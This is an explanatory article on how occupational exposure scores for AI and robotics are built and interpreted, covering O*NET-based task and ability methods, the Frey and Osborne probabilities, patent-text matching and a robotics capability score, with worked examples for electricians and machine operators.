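# Occupational AI exposure scores and automation risk in skilled trades and machine operation

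## What an occupational exposure score measures

An occupational exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work overlaps with what a technology can do. Economists and computer scientists compute these scores for nearly every occupation in the United States, usually for artificial intelligence (AI) and sometimes for robots, and then rank the occupations from most to least exposed. The OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the International Labour Organization use such scores to describe which workers AI may affect. Readers often mistake the scores for probabilities of job loss.

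The rankings are hardest to reconcile for manual work. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations*, compared job tasks with the text of AI patents and placed machinists fifteenth among the most affected occupations, one place above radiologists. Manual trades are near the bottom of rankings built around language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, found an average score of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for occupations learned through an apprenticeship, compared with 0.30 across all occupations. They also listed 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics and power-line installers.

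Both results can be right, because the two teams asked about different technologies and scored the jobs in different ways.

### O\*NET, tasks and abilities

Most scores are based on O\*NET, a public database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview* reports 923 occupations with full data and more than 19,000 task statements. The department updates the database by surveying workers in each occupation and, in some cases, also asking occupation experts.

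O\*NET OnLine's *Electricians* entry has 21 tasks. Many are what an outsider would expect, such as pulling cable through conduit, working from ladders and connecting wires to circuit breakers. Others involve estimating costs, keeping records, training other workers and maintaining a licence. In the survey behind the entry, 96% of respondents said they use their hands continually or almost continually, and 93% described the job as not at all automated.

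A task-based score starts from a list of the occupation's tasks. Someone rates each task for its overlap with the technology, and the ratings add up to a score for the occupation.

An ability-based score leaves the tasks aside and starts from the human abilities that a job needs. O\*NET distinguishes 52 of them, from arm-hand steadiness to oral comprehension. The best-known example is AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, set out step by step. They take ten AI applications, such as image recognition, translation and strategy games, and use survey answers from online workers to rate how closely each application relates to each ability. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure. An occupation's score is the average of the 52 ability exposures, weighted by how prevalent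 and how important each ability is in that occupation:

AIOE = Σ (ability exposure × prevalence × importance) ÷ Σ (prevalence × importance)

An ability-based score can give a rather different picture of a tradesperson. *Electricians*, a careers-site profile that rates the abilities the job needs, gives its highest ratings, 75% each, to near vision and problem sensitivity (noticing that something is wrong or about to go wrong), followed by deductive and inductive reasoning at 72%. An ability-based score therefore registers some overlap with AI wherever a job calls for reasoning, even if the reasoning happens during physical work.

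Septiandri and colleagues object that abilities are too coarse for measuring exposure. "Information ordering" covers both designing a database and filing library cards alphabetically, and an ability-based score does not distinguish between them. The same worry applies to manual dexterity, which a worker needs both at a sewing machine and inside a crowded junction box. Eloundou and colleagues, who use task lists, concede that it is unclear how far an occupation can be broken down into tasks, and whether this method misses unwritten skills that competent workers use. They write that if the breakdown represents the work poorly, their analysis "would largely be invalidated."

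### The steps of a task-based score

The first step is to choose the technology, and for manual work this choice largely determines the score. Eloundou and colleagues asked raters to imagine a language model that reads and writes text and can handle about 2,000 words of context. The imagined worker uses it through a laptop and has no other physical tools, including robots.

Next comes the rating of each task. The question is whether access to the system could cut the time for the task by at least half, at equal quality, for a worker of average expertise. Equal quality means that whoever receives the result would not notice or care that AI had helped. The rubric, as such a set of rating instructions is called, has four classes:

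- **E0, no exposure:** the system cannot halve the time, or quality would suffer.
- **E1, direct exposure:** the language model alone can halve it, as with translating a text or summarising a document.
- **E2, exposure through added software:** the model alone is not enough, but a rater can easily imagine software built on it that would halve the time.
- **E3, exposure through images:** halving the time also takes a system that can read or create images. The published analyses merge this class with E2.

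One example given to raters, in which inspectors adjust, clean or repair equipment, is labeled E0 because more than half of the task must be done by hand. The low scores of the manual trades follow almost directly from this rule, and they would stay low no matter how well the language model understood wiring diagrams.

Annotators who had reviewed the output of earlier OpenAI models rated most work activities, and the authors labelled those that clearly needed physical effort or manual dexterity. GPT-4 separately rated every task. The raters did not have to know the trades, and the authors name the narrow occupational background of their annotators as a limitation. They also call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and under it a task that AI could shorten by 40% counts as not exposed.

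A label of this kind is hard to check afterwards. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes the method as a black box because the rater weighs the technology, the task and the fit between them all at once and gives only a final label. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, report a replication in which three newer language models applied the same rubric and mean exposure differed 3.6-fold. Ratings of purely physical work were stable. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical work, and the latter include many of the skilled trades.

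The last step is to weight the tasks and add them up. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write the sum in its clearest form:

score = Σ (share of working time × rating)

A task is rated 0 if it is E0, 1 if it is E1, and δ if it is E2 or E3. The integration weight δ (delta), from 0 to 1, is how much a speed-up counts if it would need further software or equipment. Eloundou and colleagues published scores for three values of δ, called α (δ = 0), β (δ = 0.5) and ζ (δ = 1), and treat β as the main one.

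They did not weight tasks by time, however. In their occupation scores, a task that O\*NET marks as "core" counts twice as much as a "supplemental" one. For electricians, 20 of the 21 tasks are core, so nearly all tasks count equally. Fastening switch boxes to walls counts as much as installing and maintaining wiring, and so does the business paperwork. Mouchel and colleagues instead weight tasks by time shares, which they estimate from O\*NET's survey answers on how often workers do each task.

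### A worked example

The electrician in this table is invented, and so are the time shares and the labels. They serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Task | Share of time | Class | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing wiring | 40% | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault-finding | 25% | E2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Supervising | 15% | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading plans and code | 10% | E1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
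| Estimates and paperwork | 10% | E1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Score** | 100% | | **0.20** | **0.325** | **0.45** |

The score more than doubles between the first column and the last, even though the electrician's job and the AI are the same in both. The score also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If all five tasks count equally, the score at δ = 0.5 rises from 0.325 to 0.50, because the two desk tasks then make up two-fifths of the job instead of one-fifth.

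A score of 0.45 implies that AI could save the electrician at least 22.5% of the week, not that it could do 45% of the job. In a 40-hour week, the two E1 tasks take eight hours, and halving them frees four. Fault-finding takes another ten hours, and halving it would free five more if someone built the software. The total of nine hours assumes that every label is correct and that the electrician uses every tool. The actual saving could be larger, since the rubric sets a minimum of half and no maximum.

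The label on fault-finding is also debatable. Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available language models split each task into steps and label it by the step that takes up most of the time. If most of our electrician's ten hours go to opening panels and reaching hidden cable, the label becomes E0 and the score is 0.20 at any value of δ. If they go to working out which circuit has failed, E2 seems fair. A one-line task description often doesn't give enough detail to tell which label applies.

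The choice of δ changes the national count of exposed workers by tens of millions. Using the Eloundou ratings, Mouchel and colleagues counted the US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5 and found 5.5 million at δ = 0, 36.2 million at δ = 0.5 and 74.1 million at δ = 1. They regard δ as a judgement about how much unrealised potential should count today, which no data can settle, and they ask anyone who publishes an index to report the results under several values. That seems right, because a count of "exposed workers" is close to meaningless without its δ.

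### Exposure, feasibility, adoption, displacement and employment

Discussions of AI and jobs often run five separate things together. Fault-finding in the invented job shows where they part.

*Exposure* is the rater's judgement that AI-based software could halve the time it takes to find a fault. *Technical feasibility* requires a working system that does this in a building with old wiring and missing drawings. *Adoption* means that a contractor pays for the system and the crews use it. *Displacement* follows if the same repairs then need fewer hours of electricians' work. The *change in employment* is the change in the number of electricians with jobs. It also depends on how many more repairs customers order once repairs are cheaper, and on factors unrelated to AI, such as how much building is going on.

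Exposure scores can overstate what is feasible, because an E2 label requires only that a rater can imagine suitable software. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) built an ability-based score for robots. They warn that it leaves out present hardware, cost and safety rules, and so gives an upper bound on where physical automation could matter. Scores can also become too low as models improve. The 2023 rubric was based on a model limited to 2,000 words that could not look up recent facts, while Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 version is based on one that plans, browses the web and works inside ordinary office software. An electrician's estimates and paperwork may well be more exposed to language models now than the 2023 labels suggest, but installing wiring is not.

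Adoption lags far behind feasibility even in office work. Sartor and colleagues cite one estimate that language models could complete about half of the text-based tasks open to them at average human quality or better, and another that only 11% of S&P 500 companies have integrated AI deeply. They also cite computer vision research in which only a minority of the exposed tasks would be worth automating at current costs.

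An exposure score also doesn't distinguish between AI replacing workers, which economists call automation, and AI helping them, which they call augmentation. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" to stay neutral between the two. They rank telemarketers as the occupation most exposed to language models, and can imagine either a bot that makes the calls or on-screen prompts that help a human caller sell more. The score would be the same in both cases. Eloundou and colleagues also define exposure without separating automation from augmentation.

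The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* says that exposure scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture." Researchers can compare employment in high- and low-scoring occupations, but they struggle to separate the effects of AI from everything else that affected those occupations in the same years. Lund and colleagues more mildly call the scores signals rather than forecasts. Their wording seems more accurate for task-based scores, because anyone who disagrees with a label can change it and recalculate the score. Under either description, a high score is not evidence that jobs have been lost.

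### What a rank says

Ranks are also difficult to interpret because they only compare occupations with each other. An occupation can rank first even if the technology can do very little of its work, or last even if the technology can do nearly all of it.

Many ability-based scores are calculated relative to other occupations. Sartor and colleagues, for example, subtract the average across occupations from each raw score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The resulting scores for their 774 occupations range from −2.38 to 2.11, with an average of zero. If every rating of how closely robot capabilities relate to human abilities were doubled, the raw scores, their average and their spread would also double, so each occupation's final score would stay the same. These scores can therefore be used to compare how much jobs overlap with robotics, but not to estimate how much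 of any job a robot could do.

Task-based scores have a meaningful zero and one, but how they rank occupations depends on choices made in building them. Mouchel and colleagues adjusted one version of their index to match records of how people use the AI system Claude, then compared its ranking of occupations with the ranking from the 2023 labels. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.92 at δ = 0.5 and 0.54 at δ = 0.

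Exposure scores differ most strikingly for pile-driver operators, who run the machines that hammer foundation piles into the ground. They rank first for exposure to robotics but last in the patent-based ranking that has machinists near the top, and they are one of the 34 occupations with no task exposed to language models. A claim that their work is "highly exposed" or "safe" can be checked only if it names the technology and the method.

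### Skilled trades and machine operators

"Manual work" also covers two groups that need separate treatment. The skilled trades are occupations with long training, such as electrician, plumber, machinist and industrial repairer. According to O\*NET OnLine, electricians complete three or four years of apprenticeship or several years of vocational training, often followed by a licensing exam. Machine operators set up, run or tend production machines or mobile equipment, usually after shorter training.

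Language-model scores hardly separate skilled trades from machine operation. The list of 34 occupations without an exposed task includes stonemasons and diesel mechanics as well as dredge operators and paving machine operators, because the rubric gives E0 to any task done mostly by hand or at the controls of a machine. Robot scores separate the two groups more. Drivers and machine operators fill much of the top 20 in the ranking by Sartor and colleagues, while electricians, plumbers and machinists are absent from it.

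Machine operators and skilled tradespeople would plausibly fare differently in practice. An operator's work is already organised around a machine, often in one place and with one kind of product, so further automation depends on whether the machine can run without a person beside it. An electrician works in a different building each week and has to find out what is wrong before fixing it. The boundary between the groups is not sharp, though. Machinists and operators of computer-controlled machine tools can work in the same shop on the same kind of lathe, although machinists train for longer and operators do much of the routine running.

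## Scores from expert labels and patent texts

In *The Future of Employment*, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation within a decade or two. This is the most quoted figure on automation and jobs. The paper appeared in a journal in 2017. Careers websites and commercial indexes still use its percentages for individual occupations, or percentages calculated in much the same way. Frey and Osborne wrote of a "probability of computerisation", which may be one reason people read occupational scores as forecasts. Later researchers mostly chose the word "exposure".

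### Seventy labels and nine variables

Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not automatable. An occupation counted as automatable if state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They chose occupations they felt highly confident about labelling and left the other 632 unlabelled.

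To extend the labels, they described every occupation by nine O\*NET variables, which represent three "engineering bottlenecks", or kinds of work that machines were bad at in 2013. Three variables represent perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions), two represent creative intelligence (originality and fine arts), and four represent social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others).

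Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model, called a Gaussian process classifier, to predict the 70 labels from the nine variables, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations is automatable. The probability is near 1 if an occupation's ratings resemble those of the jobs labelled automatable, and near 0 if they resemble those of the jobs labelled not automatable. They classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk.

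This probability estimates only how likely an occupation with these nine ratings would be to carry the label "automatable". The calculation used no records of jobs lost to machines, so a value of 90% does not mean that nine in ten jobs will disappear, or that the occupation has a 90% chance of disappearing.

The careers site AIJobWatch reprints some of the 2013 results. It lists the probability of automation as 15% for electricians, 90% for patternmakers, who make the metal and plastic patterns that foundries use to shape moulds, and 98% for milling-machine setters, who set up and run the machines that cut metal and plastic parts to shape. The variable for cramped spaces probably helps explain the large gap between the building trade and machine operation, since an electrician often works in an attic or behind a panel, while a milling machine stands on an open shop floor.

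The classifier's reliability is uncertain. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that the experts labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94% probability of automation. Either the experts misjudged the job, or the nine variables leave out whatever makes it hard to automate.

The same critique objects to how the 70 occupations were chosen. Frey and Osborne argued that using only labels they were confident about would reduce subjective bias, but experts who agree can all be wrong in the same direction. Experts also tend to be most confident about jobs that are very easy or very hard to automate, and a model trained on those jobs has little basis for scoring jobs that mix routine work with improvisation, as much repair work does.

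### Later checks on the 47%

The best-known objection is that the scores apply to whole occupations, but an occupation consists of many tasks, and a machine that can do most of them may not be able to replace the worker. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) gives the example of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, whose probability of automation was 98% even though some of their tasks are hard to automate.

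Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, redid Frey and Osborne's estimate using an international survey in which workers report what they do at work. Two people with the same job title could therefore get different probabilities. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with workers' tasks, then used each worker's own tasks to predict a probability for that worker. The estimated share of US jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%.

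The recalculation is a strong argument against treating everyone in an occupation alike, but a weaker one for the 9% figure itself, because the new estimate is still based on probabilities derived from the same 70 labels. Someone who thinks the experts were too optimistic about machines in 2013 therefore has no more reason to believe the 9% than the 47%. Part of the drop may also be arithmetical, because predictions for individual workers tend to cluster nearer the middle than the original occupational figures, so fewer cross the 70% line.

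*Behind the headline number*, a review of Frey and Osborne's work, tested their 2013 probabilities more directly by comparing them with changes in US employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018. Economists already had a simpler way to predict which jobs technology would shrink, based on how routine their tasks are. Once the comparison controlled for how routine the tasks were, the probabilities added nothing useful. The review also concluded that the method's main weakness was the subjective decision to label some occupations fully automatable.

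The comparison covers only five years, so it doesn't refute a forecast for ten to twenty, but it weakens the case for using the percentages to predict which occupations will shrink next. A trade with a figure of 15% may well be safer than an operator's job with 98%, but a much cruder measure of routine work would have been at least as informative.

In 2026 slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady writes that technical advances since 2017 have eased many aspects of all three bottlenecks. Systems that generate text and images weaken the creative and social bottlenecks, which kept many professional jobs at low risk in 2013. The low figure for electricians probably owed more to the need for dexterity and work in awkward spaces, which only better robots would overcome.

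The 2013 numbers have nonetheless remained influential. The UK's Office for National Statistics calls the study a blueprint that others either build on or try to replicate, and it has published its own probabilities of automation for 2011 and 2017. Lightcast's *Automation Index Methodology* describes a commercial index with a base of 100. Lightcast estimates how much time each occupation spends on different tasks, then fits those shares to the 2013 probabilities to find which tasks are associated with high risk. The index is therefore based indirectly on a group of researchers' opinions about 70 jobs in 2013.

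### Where the Planera percentages come from

In April 2026 the construction-scheduling company Planera published a ranking of more than 55 manual occupations by automation risk. CFOtech US's *Production, service roles face highest automation risk* (2026) lists patternmakers first at 99%, followed by loading-machine operators in underground mines at 97% and milling-machine setters at 91%. Innovative Human Capital's *The Jobs AI Can't Replace* covers the low end of the ranking, with electricians at 14%, heating and cooling mechanics at 20% and plumbers at 21%.

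Planera paired these percentages with employment projections to 2034, and the projected declines are much smaller. Employment of patternmakers is projected to fall by 24.4%, or roughly 380 of the 1,570 jobs in the United States in 2024. For milling-machine setters, the projected fall is 14.4%, or about 2,000 of 13,810 jobs. Reading the patternmakers' 99% as the chance that the occupation disappears by 2034 would contradict the projection, in which about three-quarters of the jobs remain.

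Press coverage blurred the difference. Innovative Human Capital's *Jobs Most Vulnerable to Automation* introduces the top ten as occupations that "will be fully automated in the near future". *Vulnerable Trades*, an article on a manufacturing news site, presents the 14.4% as the share of milling-machine setters who "risk losing their jobs". The figure is the projected net change in the number of jobs from all causes. Some of that decline can come from employers not replacing people who retire, and changes in demand may contribute as much as new machines.

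None of this coverage gives a source for the risk percentages. In *Report identifies the physical and manual occupations facing the highest risk*, Werner refers to one of the inputs only as "automation risk scores".

Planera's numbers appear to come from a website called Will Robots Take My Job. Fortune (2017) reported that the site's two creators combined the 2013 Oxford research with official labour statistics so that visitors could look up their own jobs. According to its *About* page, the site later switched to its own estimates, made by a similar method, and in 2019 began polling visitors on how likely each occupation is to be automated. On the Swedish version of the electricians' page, *Elektriker*, the model's estimate is 7%, the poll's is 21%, and the headline figure is their average, 14%, which is the same as Planera's.

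The blog Mr Branding (2025) reposted a table of the site's figures from July 2025, which allows a wider comparison. The table covers 13 of the 20 occupations in Planera's two top-ten lists. For 12 of the 13, the average of the modelled risk and the visitors' vote is within 1.5 points of Planera's percentage. Sewing-machine operators, for example, have a modelled risk of 100% and a vote of 70%, and Planera lists them at 85%. The exception is underground loading-machine operators, whose average would be 79%, but Planera lists them at 97%, which is the modelled figure alone. For patternmakers, Planera's 99% is also closer to the modelled figure than to the average of 98%. Perhaps the site leaves the poll out of its headline figure when few people have voted, since its 2026 entry for patternmakers lists only nine votes. These matches don't prove that Planera took its numbers from the site, but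 they make any other source very unlikely.

The modelled half of the average uses a familiar method. *How our automation-risk scores are calculated*, which appears to be the same site's current method page, describes how the site's owner starts with occupations that clearly need a human or clearly don't, trains a machine-learning model on O\*NET data and applies it to the rest. The page also warns that a score is "not a prediction that every job will disappear by a specific date," but the numbers were passed on without that warning.

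By June 2026 the site had revised its model, and some of the percentages moved a long way.

| | Electricians | Patternmakers | Milling-machine setters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 15% | 90% | 98% |
| Site's model, July 2025 | 7% | 99% | 100% |
| Visitors' vote, July 2025 | 20% | 97% | 81% |
| Planera, April 2026 | 14% | 99% | 91% |
| Site's revised model, 2026 | 27% | 71% | 86% |
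| Projected employment change to 2034 | +9.5% | −24.4% | −14.4% |

The score for patternmakers fell by 28 points, and the score for the site's electricians entry rose by 20. The method page lists reasons including updated O\*NET data and a move away from "simple task automation" towards the replacement of whole roles. Changes in foundries and on building sites within a year don't explain shifts this large. Patternmakers were above milling-machine setters in Planera's ranking and are now well below them.

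Mr Branding reports an accuracy of more than 91% for the July 2025 model. This presumably means that the model reproduces most of the hand labels, because the question on the site is whether a job will be replaced within the next 20 years, and nobody can check the answers against actual outcomes yet.

The reposted table also lists projected job growth for each occupation, which allows a rough comparison with the modelled risk. The two often agree. Sewing-machine operators, for example, have a risk of 100% and a projected fall in jobs of 13.2%. But semiconductor processing technicians also have a risk of 100%, and their jobs are projected to grow by 13%. Installers of manufactured buildings and mobile homes have a risk of 0% and a projected fall of 19.6%. The projections can also be wrong, but anyone choosing a trade would learn more from them than from the risk percentages, because they at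 least concern the number of jobs.

### From patent titles to whole abstracts

Researchers can use patents to score an occupation, such as machinist, without first asking experts whether it is automatable. Inventors file patents continually and describe in them what a new technology is for, and a computer can compare that wording with the wording of job tasks.

In an influential early attempt to score exposure, the economist Michael Webb compared verb-noun pairs in job tasks with those in the titles of AI patents. The hypothetical task "inspect wiring" would count as more exposed if many AI patent titles contained the pair *inspect* and *wiring*. The method is transparent, but it matches words without regard to their meaning. Septiandri and colleagues give the example of "bank", which can be a data bank or a financial institution. They also examined the matches between tasks and patents that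 such methods produce, and report that these miss relevant patents and include spurious ones.

Their own AI Impact measure (AII) compares whole texts. It uses 24,758 AI patents filed in the United States between 2015 and 2022 and 17,879 distinct task descriptions from O\*NET.

1. A language model called Sentence-T5 converts each task description, and each patent's title and abstract, into a list of numbers known as an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists.
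2. For every pair of task and patent, the researchers compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction.
3. For each task they keep only the most similar patent and discard the others.
4. They rank all tasks by this best similarity and count those above the 90th percentile as affected by AI.
5. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks above that cut-off:

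AII = tasks above the cut-off ÷ all tasks of the occupation

Septiandri and colleagues kept only the most relevant patent for each task so that loosely related patents would not dilute the match. As a result, one stray patent among nearly 25,000 is enough to mark a task as affected.

Of the 29 tasks machinists have, 12 are above the cut-off, so their score is 0.41. Operators of computer-controlled machine tools also score 0.41, with 11 of 27 tasks above the cut-off. Industrial truck and tractor operators, who drive forklifts and similar vehicles, score 0.45, with 5 of 11. About a tenth of all tasks pass the cut-off, so each of these occupations has around four times the overall share.

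The small numbers make the ranking fragile. This table shows what would happen if a single match went the other way.

| Occupation | Rank | One match fewer | Published score | One match more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 10 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Machinists | 15 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Computer-controlled tool operators | 18 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The twentieth occupation on the list has a score of 0.40, so one match fewer would remove any of these three from the top 20. One more would lift the truck operators from tenth place to third. The quality of individual matches therefore matters, and it is mixed in the published examples.

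For each of the 20 highest-scoring occupations, Septiandri and colleagues list the task and patent with the greatest similarity. The machinists' pair is sensible. It matches machining parts with lathes, milling machines and similar tools to a patent for a "machining equipment system and manufacturing system", with a similarity of 0.844. The truck operators' pair matches driving a truck to a patent on autonomous truck unloading in mining and construction. The two are related, but a mine is a very different setting from a warehouse.

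The pair for computer-controlled tool operators is hard to defend. The task is to change machine programs and enter new specifications on a computer. The matching patent is about registering "configuration changes of a network element in a blockchain ledger", which concerns computer network management and has no evident connection with cutting metal. Both texts mention changing settings on a computer, which seems to be enough to produce the match. This is the closest match the method found for any of the occupation's 27 tasks, so there is little reason to expect the weaker ones to be better. Its similarity of 0.837 is only 0.007 below that of the machinists' sensible pair, so the score evidently doesn't distinguish real applications from similar wording.

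### Why machine work scores high

The choice of patents is part of the explanation. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Kim, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) follows the same procedure for selecting AI patents and lists the search terms. Most are predictable, such as "machine learning", "neural network" and "computer vision", but the list also contains "robot", "planning" and "control methods". A patent on the control of a machine tool can therefore qualify as an AI patent, and its abstract will share words with the tasks of people who control machine tools. The language-model rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, by contrast, excluded robots and other physical tools.

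Patents also often describe machines. Firms that make lathes, forklifts or scanners patent their products and describe spindles, loads and images in detail. Task descriptions for jobs that use this equipment contain many of the same nouns. The top 20 occupations include machinists, tool operators, tool programmers, textile machine operators and several occupations that run medical scanners. The 20 lowest include floor sanders, rebar workers, painters' helpers and layers of paving stones. These people work mostly with hand tools or simple powered equipment, and presumably few inventors of AI systems write about them. Electricians appear in neither list.

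Operating a machine does not guarantee a high score, though. Pile-driver operators and dredge operators have the two lowest scores of all occupations, probably because few AI patents between 2015 and 2022 described their machines. Automating a pile driver might require no major advance over the technology that already steers other construction equipment, but the method cannot account for this until a patent describes similar work.

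The 90th-percentile cut-off marks a tenth of the tasks as affected, whatever the technology can do. The method would label about 1,800 of the 17,879 tasks as affected even if every AI patent from these years were worthless, or if the patents described machines able to do all human work. Septiandri and colleagues present the measure as one that adjusts to new inventions. New patents can change which tasks rank highest, but they can't raise the number of affected tasks as long as researchers recompute the percentile each time. An AII of 0.41 therefore shows how machinists compare with other workers, even though it looks like a share of their job.

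Septiandri and colleagues don't always keep to this reading. They write that 45% of the tasks of truck and tractor operators "have been automated", based on five matches between texts. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, but it doesn't establish that anyone has built the machine at a price a warehouse would pay, or that the machine works safely around people. The score also doesn't weight tasks by working time.

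A task can closely match a patent even when the invention might increase demand for that task. Electro-mechanical and mechatronics technicians, who install and repair automated equipment, rank sixth, with 18 of their 35 tasks affected. Their closest match pairs the task of training robots with a patent for a robot-training method, and its similarity of 0.885 is the highest of any pair listed for the top 20 occupations. If the invention succeeds, a technician may train each robot faster, but there may also be far more robots to train. This occupation is the closest in the top 20 to industrial repair, and its high score partly reflects that its members work on the technology itself.

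Low scores need the same caution. The 20 least affected occupations include proofreaders, insurance underwriters and team assemblers. Language models can now check a text for errors in seconds, but the patents stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Assembly is also a classic use of industrial robots. If the measure can miss proofreading, a low score for paving or floor sanding is poor evidence that those jobs can't be automated.

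The results also support opposite headlines. *Yes, AI will upend many jobs, just not the ones you imagined*, Nokia's account of its own researchers' study, presents the findings as a challenge to fears about blue-collar work and says that highly technical white-collar jobs face more disruption. Average scores support that, since they are highest for jobs that need an associate or bachelor's degree. But machinists still rank near the top.

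### The test against robots and software

The best argument for the patent method is that it has been tested against historical data, as few exposure scores have. Septiandri and colleagues replaced the AI patents with patents on industrial robots, recalculated the scores and compared them with US census data on jobs and wages from 1980 to 2010. They used Webb's statistical approach, which adjusts for industry, education, the growing gap between high and low wages, and how easily firms can move a job abroad. Exposure to robot patents was associated with a 9% fall in employment and a 4% fall in wages, and exposure to software patents with falls of 10% and 7%.

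These results agree in direction with Webb's but are smaller. Septiandri and colleagues think Webb overestimated the effects because his keyword method produced wrong matches. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, because if the text matches were only noise, occupations with high scores should have done no worse than the rest over those 30 years.

This is a stronger reason to take a high score seriously for machine operators than for any other group in the ranking. Robots in those decades went mainly into factories, and the patents describing them resemble the tasks of factory workers. But the test covers robots and software, which were already widely used by 2010, so it provides little evidence about AI patents, most of which may never be used. The paper's claim that robots "led to" the decline is also stronger than a comparison of occupations can support, since the same jobs faced other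 pressures that the controls may not fully remove. Studies that track where firms installed robots can get closer to cause and effect. The decline was also 9% over three decades, which is far short of an occupation disappearing.

In their conclusions, Septiandri and colleagues expect some of the most affected workers, such as neurologists and air traffic controllers, to keep their jobs and get help from AI. They note that several of the affected sectors are short of staff. They also cite research on long-haul truck drivers. AI has not replaced these drivers, but they now work with devices that monitor their health.

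### Consolidating and disruptive patents

Kim and colleagues ask what kind of invention is involved when a patent resembles a manual task. Some inventions improve an existing line of technology, and some start a new one. To separate them, the researchers used a measure of how later patents cite an earlier one:

D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later patents that cite only the patent in question, *b* the number that cite both it and the older patents it drew on, and *c* the number that cite only those older patents. If ten later patents cite only the new one, two cite both and eight cite only its predecessors, D is (10 − 2) ÷ 20, or 0.4. The higher D is, the more later inventors treated the patent as a fresh starting point instead of going back to what came before.

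They calculated this for 3,237 AI patents from 2015 to 2019, leaving out more recent ones that had not had time to collect citations. They called the quarter with the highest values disruptive and the quarter with the lowest consolidating. They then matched patents to O\*NET tasks using Septiandri and colleagues' method and 90th-percentile cut-off. This linked 397 tasks to disruptive patents and 536 to consolidating ones. GPT-4o classified tasks as mental or physical, predictable or unpredictable, and solitary or collaborative, and 24 people checked its labels.

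The tasks linked to consolidating patents were physical, predictable and solitary far more often than chance would produce. To test this, Kim and colleagues shuffled the task labels many times and expressed the real result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the shuffled average. The z-scores were 6.7 for physical work, 6.6 for predictable work and 4.8 for solitary work. Disruptive patents were linked to mental tasks, with a z-score of 3.8. Their link to unpredictable tasks was too weak to rule out chance, with a z-score of 1.2. Among industries, consolidating patents were most over-represented in manufacturing, followed at some distance by construction.

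This fits a machine operator's work better than an electrician's. Running a lathe through a batch of identical parts is physical, predictable and mostly solitary, while an electrician's fault-finding is physical but unpredictable and often involves other people on the site. If the pattern holds, the AI inventions closest to manual work in those years mostly extended automation that factories already had, and were less useful to a trade whose main difficulty is dealing with unexpected problems.

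The term "consolidating" describes how inventors cite each other, not whether jobs are secure. A consolidating patent that modestly improves a robot's grip may let a factory run a machine without an operator, while a disruptive patent that founds a new field may never be used outside the laboratory. Kim and colleagues say they did not test whether the tasks linked to AI patents led to lost or changed jobs. They did find that industries with a larger share of unfilled jobs in 2022 also had more tasks linked to disruptive patents, with a correlation of 0.73 after they excluded hotels and restaurants as an outlier. For consolidating patents, the kind closest to machine work, the correlation was 0.36 and not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether those inventions are going where employers can't find workers or where they already have them.

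## Scores from lists of robot capabilities

Sartor and colleagues published the Robotics Occupational Exposure (ROE) score in October 2026. It estimates which jobs would overlap with robots that researchers are still trying to build, ones that could switch between tasks and workplaces without new programming each time. Patents describe machines that someone has already designed, so ROE instead starts from a list of what robots in general are supposed to be able to do. It adapts the ability-based method of AIOE, which Seamans also helped to develop.

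### Sixteen capabilities and 52 abilities

The researchers drew up the list from 78 academic, industry and standards documents on robotics. They used Google's Gemini model to extract the capabilities mentioned in each document and merge them into 16. Four concern manipulation: grasping, fine movements within the hand, using tools, and handling soft or unpredictable objects. The others include moving over ground, planning a route, seeing, sensing touch and force, reasoning about a task, and physically helping a person.

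Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated how closely each capability relates to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 for unrelated to 4 for strongly related. It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, five times each in the role of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. The average rating, divided by four, is the pair's value, between 0 and 1. For finger dexterity, fine in-hand movement gets 1 and flying or swimming gets 0.

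The rest is arithmetic:

1. For each ability, the researchers add up the 16 values. The total, R, can be anything from 0 to 16. Manual dexterity gets 7.00. Each of the four manipulation capabilities contributes a full point, physical collaboration adds 0.97, and the other 11 add about 2 between them.
2. For each occupation, they average R over the abilities. An ability has more weight if O\*NET rates it as more important to the job, or if the job needs it at a higher level.
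3. They convert the result into standard deviations above or below the average occupation.

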